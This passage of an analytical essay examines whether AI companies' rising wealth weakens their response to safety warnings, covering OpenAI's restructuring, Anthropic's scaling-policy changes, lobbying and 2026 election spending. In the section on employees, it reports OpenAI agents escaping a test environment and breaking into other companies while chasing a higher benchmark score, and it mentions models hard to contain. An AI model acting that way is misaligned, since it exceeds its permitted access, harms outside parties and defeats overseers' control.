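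Surveys of AI researchers could help to separate the explanations. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported a survey of 2,778 researchers from late 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Because these figures pool all respondents, they can't show whether working for a developer lowers a person's estimate. Comparing industry researchers with academic ones would be more informative, but people who fear AI may avoid industry, or join certain firms because they want to make AI safer. The best approach would be to survey the same people before and after they joined a developer, and promise them anonymity.

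### Founders who warned while growing rich

The claim that wealth stops people from hearing warnings fits the leaders of the main AI companies poorly, because several of them issued the warnings. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023, when their companies were already worth billions, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei was still publishing long warnings in January 2026, after Anthropic's value had risen sharply.

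Most of the AI founders who warned of extinction began doing so before they had much to sell. This counts against some critics' view that the warnings are advertising, meant to make the product seem impressively powerful. If the critics were right, more of the people who profit from AI should be giving such warnings. Yet Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training large models, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

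Their record isn't uniform, though. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. This could be because money changed his beliefs, because investors made him more careful about what he said, or because eight years of working with AI systems reassured him.

Warning other people is also different from heeding a warning. A founder can say that AI in general might be catastrophic without delaying a product or losing revenue. Accepting a colleague's report that next month's model is unsafe requires a far greater sacrifice, and the founders' public statements are weak evidence of how they respond to such reports.

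### From the laboratory to the head of a firm

No experiment described here varied anyone's wealth, and few of the participants had ever run anything. See and colleagues' closest study to a workplace setting was a survey of future business students, who were 28 years old on average and had about seven people reporting to them. It found the smallest effect of any of their studies. Coworkers in the survey also rated people who took advice much higher on leadership, which suggests that some organisations promote good listeners.

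The effect could be weaker or stronger in people running a firm than in people guessing the value of coins. An executive can question an adviser, commission a second opinion and wait a month before deciding. But an executive also holds power for years rather than minutes, and depends on subordinates who may be afraid to bring bad news. Many founders grew rich by ignoring people who told them they would fail. That teaches them to trust their own judgement, but the lesson is misleading because the founders who ignored the same advice and failed are no longer running companies.

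The findings on self-interest probably apply to developers better than those on power. Researchers have found self-serving judgement in working negotiators as well as students, and the securitisation managers backed their optimism with their own savings. How strongly this bias affects the head of an AI firm is unknown. But a developer may sincerely say that a product is safe and be wrong because of what the product is worth to them, and a regulator who checks only for dishonesty would miss the error.

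## Safety commitments at AI companies as their value grew

OpenAI and Anthropic made safety promises when they were worth far less than they are now, and both have since changed some of them. These promises are a better test of the four-link argument than the founders' public warnings, because keeping the promises could cost the companies money.

### OpenAI's profit caps and exit agreements

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founding announcement described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In March 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money from investors because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the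 company, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The board used its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days with a mostly new board. The staff stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, though they cited the board's handling of the dismissal as their reason. Whatever the staff's motive, the board's legal power had little effect once they and Microsoft could take the business elsewhere.

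In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and removed its caps on profit. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

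The prospect of new investment drove this change fairly directly. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round, it reserved the right to halve its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI's rising valuation was therefore partly a result of loosening its commitments to the nonprofit, and possibly also a cause.

OpenAI's wealth also gave it a way to keep people quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and never to mention the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that his stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had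 not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and had Altman's signature on them. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and not to punish those who go public if other routes fail. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. OpenAI answered that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

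The silence of former employees before May 2024 is thus weak evidence that they had no worries. The threat also grew with the company's value. Former employees whose stakes were worth more had more to lose by speaking, which can suppress warnings even if no one's beliefs change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to guard it better against theft and misuse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up.

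The promise always had an exception, which became broader over time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

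Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026, removed the promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model moved to the industry recommendations. The old policy set strict future safeguards that Anthropic could relax if competitors had none. The new one sets looser safeguards, which Anthropic will tighten if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place.

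Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The evidence of danger was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive too.
- Governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to provide. The research organisation RAND says that its highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

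Executives emphasized competition more when they spoke to the press. One told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

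Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because it might then have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop. They came to see the new version as better than a promise that Anthropic would not keep, partly because they had doubted that it would ever pause. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

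Anthropic's reasons may all be true, and none of them concerns its profits. Yet a promise to pause matters only if the company later wants to continue. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the purpose of the old promise was to bind the company when it was tempted to continue.

### The share offering and the MisAnthropic Statement

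Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The offering raised more than $81 billion, a record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed.

This time the center targeted Amodei's own company. The day before the offering, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories range from safety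 researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

It is unfair to say Anthropic made the February change "quietly", because the company announced and explained it on its website. The word better describes the 2024 exception, which Anthropic put in a footnote.

Amodei had answered similar criticism a month earlier, in a post that Constantin (2026) describes in *I take responsibility*. He defended what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and added that this works only if the company is at the frontier. If that is right, Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to stay ahead. The two almost always support the same decisions, so it is hard for anyone, including Amodei, to know which is driving Anthropic's decisions.

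### Employees and the slowdown debate

In the summer of 2026, the debate about slowing AI development spread to the companies themselves. According to Axios, on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

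That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging the US government to support an international system capable of slowing AI development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" stopped any company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the petition is not clear evidence that staff were rebelling against their employers. Asking for rules that bind everyone also carries little risk if the government is likely to refuse.

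*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) describes how Amodei published an essay on 12 September arguing that the industry should increase AI's capabilities more slowly. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman promised the same within hours. The government rejected the idea of slowing down. President Trump called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy" two days after it was published, and had already said that slowing down would help China.

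In October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive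 details before sharing material.

The public record does not show who is right. Even if a company has good reasons to enforce confidentiality, its remaining staff may conclude that it is safer not to talk to evaluators. The three researchers said they feared this had already happened. If OpenAI's account is accurate, this silence would still matter, because outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look.

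*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) is based on interviews with more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits first.

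OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. This last point is a good one, because a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, and a model that is hard to contain is also dangerous inside the company.

These interviews are some of the best evidence that leaders and staff see the risks differently, but the two dozen people interviewed were willing to talk to a reporter and may not represent the thousands who were not interviewed. Leaders were also still speaking publicly about the risks. Mills notes that Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

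### Decisions that cost money

Some warnings changed what the companies did. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and tightened its security, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). On 28 September it held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that it did so because its own researchers were concerned. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Politics may have affected the timing of the announcement, which came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, but OpenAI would have released the model if it had ignored its safety staff.

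Anthropic delayed longer. Constantin reports Amodei's account that the company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that were using the models to defend against such attacks. Amodei said the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He listed it among nine decisions that set the company back. He chose the list to defend Anthropic, so it leaves out any warnings the company rejected, but anyone can check the Mythos release dates.

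Some of the bodies meant to restrain the companies also kept their powers. OpenAI's safety committee can still stop the release of a model, and Delaware's attorney general obtained written commitments to that effect before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve some of the risk reports it now publishes. According to Williams and Freund, this applies when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The events of November 2023 are a reason not to rely too heavily on such formal powers.

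### Wealth and the rival explanations

The table gives each company's most recent valuation at the time of the main changes, mostly from funding rounds and share sales.

| Date | Company | Change | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI | Creates a company with capped profits | None published |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | About $4 billion |
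| May 2024 | OpenAI | Withdraws the threat to vested equity | About $86 billion |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Widens the exception for competitors | About $18 billion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Introduces stricter safeguards against weapons misuse | $61.5 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Removes the caps on profit | $500 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause | $380 billion |
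| September 2026 | OpenAI | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | About $850 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Sells shares to the public | $1.5 trillion |

Both companies grew more valuable throughout the period, so their rising value coincided with the stricter safeguards and the delayed model as well as the broken promise. Over the same years, the models became more powerful, computing costs rose and competition increased. The histories of two companies are not enough to show which of these changes mattered.

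Competition explains Anthropic's February decision fairly well. Leads in AI are short. Constantin notes that by October Anthropic itself described a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting security flaws. But competitive and financial motives overlap, because a company that falls behind also loses customers and investors. One way to tell them apart is to see how a company responds to strict rules that bind every developer, since a company that only fears its rivals should welcome such rules and one protecting its profits should resist them.

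Anthropic's record is mixed by that test. It called for a coordinated pause and let in outside evaluators without waiting for others. But Williams and Freund judged in March 2026 that its efforts to get stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument required, and critics said much the same of the bill it drafted later that year. Nate Soares, who signed the November statement, makes a similar criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than others, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

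Federal hostility to regulation helps explain why no company could count on its rivals having to follow the same rules. But state attorneys general are a large part of the reason OpenAI's nonprofit kept control. Neither government policy nor competition explains the exit agreements, which no law or rival required.

New evidence about risk better explains why the companies became more cautious than why they became less cautious. OpenAI paused training and held back a model after its agents had broken into other companies. In February, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its promise when it could no longer argue strongly that its models posed little biological risk. The evidence was ambiguous but more worrying than in 2023.

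The evidence that wealth itself mattered is strongest where someone used money to apply pressure, as SoftBank did with its conditions and OpenAI did with vested equity. The evidence is much weaker that wealth made leaders stop listening. Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown when their companies were worth more than ever, and both delayed models.

These few cases are enough to show that rich developers sometimes act on warnings even when doing so hurts them, and that a published promise may no longer be in force when the company needs it. How often either happens is unknown, because outsiders rarely learn of warnings that a company quietly accepted or buried.

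Anthropic's share offering could provide a better test. Once employees can sell their shares, those who do will have less money at stake in the company and so, in Bénabou's model, less reason to deny bad news. Researchers could ask them, before and after they sell, how dangerous they think Anthropic's AI models are, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who kept their shares.

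## How an industry's wealth turns into political resistance

Wealth gives developers the means to fight corrections that others want to impose. They can hire lobbyists, pay for election advertising and employ the experts whom legislators consult. But rich industries sometimes lose political fights, so we also need to explain when wealth buys influence.

### Why five firms can outfight millions of people

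Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI firms $2 billion and give each of 330 million people a benefit worth $60. The public would gain $19.8 billion and the firms would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having, but only the firms have much reason to fight over it.

Suppose a rule would cost each of five firms $2 billion and give each citizen $60. If a $100 million campaign would cut the rule's chance of becoming law by ten percentage points, it would save each firm $200 million on average, so any one firm would profit from funding the whole campaign alone. A citizen who spends an evening writing to a senator might raise the rule's chance by one in a million, which is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to that citizen. Citizens who do nothing get the same $60 if the rule passes.

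The economist Mancur Olson built a theory on this asymmetry, which he summarised in the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008). Small groups can often act together because each member gets a noticeable share of the gain. Large groups usually need *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A trade union can make membership a condition of employment, and a professional association can offer its members journals and insurance. Consumers have no similar incentives, and Olson observed that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

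The asymmetry is weaker in some disputes about AI. A wealthy donor who cares deeply about safety can pay for a campaign alone, for the same reason one firm can. Some harms of AI also fall heavily on a few people. The neighbours of a planned data centre have much more than $60 at stake, and they live close enough together to organise easily.

### What an industry can get from a government

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler went further than Olson and argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. In return, it may get subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitutes or protection from new competitors.

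One of Stigler's examples was the American railways' campaign against trucks. By the early 1930s every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, because there the railways faced another organised group that wanted the opposite.

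Economists now call this *regulatory capture*, which means steering rules or regulators to benefit an industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Stigler admitted that his statistical results on occupational licensing were not robust, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses. Stigler also accepted that not every large industry gets what it wants.

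His theory suggests that big AI developers would ask for strict licensing to keep newcomers out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues found little sign of this in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Only three of the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. Most interviewees worried that the industry would get weak rules or none at all.

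Stigler also wrote that if political action is an investment, a group's income matters as a source of funds only when it can't easily borrow. A company with no profits will fight a rule if it expects large profits later, and its investors will pay for the fight. A *vested interest*, a group whose income or power depends on a technology continuing as it is, can therefore form around expected profits. Resistance to correcting AI could begin years before the industry becomes wealthy.

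### Elites who fear losing power

Powerful people may resist a technology more from fear of losing power than from fear of losing income. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that some nineteenth-century rulers blocked industrialisation, even though a richer country would have given them more to tax, because new technology can make a ruler easier to replace. Russia's rulers at first opposed even railways because they feared the political changes that industry would bring. British landowners supported industrialisation, although it reduced the value of their land, because they expected to stay in power.

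In one model, the rulers who block change are those who have considerable power but could still lose it. Rulers who face strong competition accept change because they would otherwise lose office, and firmly entrenched rulers accept it because they have little to fear.

Acemoglu and Robinson wrote about elites who block a new technology, whereas the worry about AI is that the technology's owners will block a correction. If their theory also applies to AI, it predicts that developers will resist a regulator who can stop a release more than an equally expensive tax, because only the regulator takes away control. Resistance also need not rise steadily with wealth, since a developer whose position no rule could threaten might accept regulation.

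The theory's account of foreign rivalry fits AI less well. In the model, an outside threat makes rulers more willing to accept change, as Russia's rulers were after losing the Crimean War. With AI, fear of China helps those who control the technology, because they can argue that correction would weaken the country.

### A toy formula for the length of the window

A simple formula shows how growing wealth could shorten an intervention window. It is an illustration only, since nobody can measure its quantities. Suppose there is already enough evidence to act, public pressure for a correction stays constant at *P*, and the industry's resistance starts at *R* and grows with its wealth at a rate *g* each year. The window closes when resistance catches up with pressure, which happens after

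*T* = ln(*P*/*R*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If pressure starts at four times resistance and the industry's wealth doubles every year, the window lasts ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 years. If wealth grows by 20 per cent a year, it lasts 7.6 years.

| Yearly growth in resistance | Pressure starts at twice resistance | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 5.1 years |
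| 100% | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

Campaigners who doubled public pressure would gain 3.8 years against a slowly growing industry but only one year against an industry that doubled annually.

The formula's weakest assumption is that pressure stays constant. People often grow more worried about a technology as it spreads. If pressure grows at a rate *h*, the denominator becomes ln((1 + *g*) / (1 + *h*)). If wealth doubles each year and pressure grows by 50 per cent a year, the window lasts 4.8 years instead of two. If pressure grows as fast as resistance, the window never closes. The formula also assumes that resistance rises in proportion to wealth, but there is good reason to doubt this in Callander's account of political power.

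### American AI laws from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Congress had passed no law on the safety of such models, so most of the political fights over regulating them took place in the states.

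California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The public record doesn't show whether he believed this or gave in to the industry.

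A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported it. Leading companies were already doing much of what the law requires. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 had said that a large company might like such a law because the company would spend little on compliance and its competitors would have to match its practices.

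New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after obtaining changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

Many in the industry wanted *preemption*, a national law or order that overrides the laws of individual states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. The order could not repeal state laws, and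 Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

The industry thus did better at weakening state laws than at abolishing them. One reason may be that an American bill can fail at many stages. A company can block a new state rule by winning once, in a committee, in either chamber or at the governor's desk, but once several states have passed laws, it has to win at every stage to get Congress to override them.

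### What the lobbying totals show

Companies must report what they spend lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported more than $24 million in 2024.

AI developers' spending on lobbying has grown quickly, but it is tiny for companies of their size. OpenAI spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, or about $6 for every million dollars of its $500 billion valuation that October. If money were the only limit on its influence, it could have spent far more.

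Lobbying totals are an imperfect measure of resistance because some lobbying supports regulation. Anthropic has lobbied for some AI rules and against others, and its filings give one total for both. The totals also leave out state lobbying and grants to universities. The imbalance between industry and everyone else is clearer. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

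### Two networks of AI money

The companies and their investors spent much more on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs. A *super PAC* is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

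Many reports of the results combined the AI industry's spending with the cryptocurrency industry's. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the two industries together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But crypto groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, including $64 million spent in Ohio trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Brown's win was a setback for the crypto industry, but it is almost no evidence about the AI industry's political influence.

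The AI money came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules to override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

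*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. That gift may still free other donors' money for campaigning.

AI developers funded both sides of the argument over regulation. Anthropic's side may hold sincere views about risk, or it may expect to cope with strict rules better than its rivals. The spending is consistent with either motive. Olson's picture of an industry united against the public is wrong in this case. A divided industry gives campaigners for regulation money they would otherwise struggle to raise, but it also gives one developer a large say in what they ask for.

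Each network also funded both parties, through one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. This hedges against the election result, and a law usually needs support in both parties to survive a change of government. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $18.5 million from pro-AI groups for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats by late October.

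### The New York primary

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Outside spending by all groups passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

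Bores lost to Micah Lasher even though Bores's side had nearly twice as much AI money. This was nominally a win for Leading the Future, but it didn't keep Bores's views out of Congress, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores later argued that all this money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The primary may still have deterred other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could attract $8 million of hostile advertising. The effect would be hard to detect, because a deterred legislator would not write the bill. It would be smaller if legislators expected Public First to help them.

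### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. The table lists the main contests in which AI groups took a side, using figures from Sataua and White.

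| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, from Leading the Future | Buckhout conceded |
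| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First | Ricketts won |

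Neither network did well, and party explains the results better than AI money does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Republicans lost six of the seven races, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. In Florida, the only race where the networks supported opposing candidates, the Democrat won with less than a third as much network money as the Republican.

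AI featured in the South Carolina campaign, where the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Some of the industry's money may have hurt Graham by supporting that attack. But Andrews also attacked Graham over the cost of living and her closeness to Trump, and nobody can say how many votes each argument changed.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues more generally that there was a backlash against AI. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats when it was published, 13 had records that the magazine rated as favourable to AI. That figure means little without the equivalent figure for Republicans who kept their seats. If nearly nine in ten of them also had favourable records, favouring AI made no apparent difference.

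### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the largest crypto super PAC, claimed victory in 86 of its 93 races, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost.

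Anyone can get a high win rate by giving to candidates who are going to win anyway. These donations may still be worthwhile for the industry, because a safe incumbent will be in office for years and may remember who helped. But they buy goodwill or access, which a high win rate makes look like power over voters.

Low win rates can also mislead, because groups often spend most on allies who are in trouble. Pro-AI groups had given Graham $4.5 million by late October, according to Rouhandeh. Since she was not an outstanding champion of AI, he interprets the money as the act of an industry desperate to keep friends. Her defeat doesn't show that the money was useless, because she might have lost by more without it. To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would need to compare similar candidates in similar races who did and did not receive it, but so few competitive races have involved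 AI money that the comparison would reveal little.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

### Votes on data centres

The industry's clearest defeat came in local ballot measures rather than candidate races. On the same day in November, voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 such measures, Stan reports.

Stigler's theory helps explain why the ballot measure on data centres turned out so differently from the fights in legislatures. He thought voters would have rejected America's quotas on imported oil, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year, in a direct vote. Instead they elected representatives who took positions on hundreds of subjects, and few people would choose a senator because of oil quotas. A politician who opposed every industry's special favour would make many determined enemies and gain little support in return.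 A ballot measure removes this protection for an industry because it asks voters about a single subject.

The burdens are also unusually concentrated and easy to see. People don't need to understand machine learning to have an opinion on a large data centre near their home. In a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community.

The score of 40 to 1 probably exaggerates the strength of opposition, because campaigners tend to put a measure on the ballot where they expect to win. Fairshake's win rate exaggerates its power for much the same reason. A local ban is also a limited correction, since it can raise the cost of computing or push construction to another county but doesn't make a model safer. Some people who vote against a data centre may not object to AI itself.

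Even so, the votes suggest that public pressure has not stayed constant. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between May 2024 and September 2026. If resistance had grown at the same rate, and pressure had stayed at four times its starting level, the window would have closed in autumn 2025 under the toy formula. A year later, the industry still had no national law overriding state laws, and its allies were losing elections partly over data centres. This is evidence against a version of the argument in which influence simply follows wealth. It is weaker evidence that strict safety rules could pass, because Congress was still only considering them in October 2026.

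### Access, expertise and the framing of the problem

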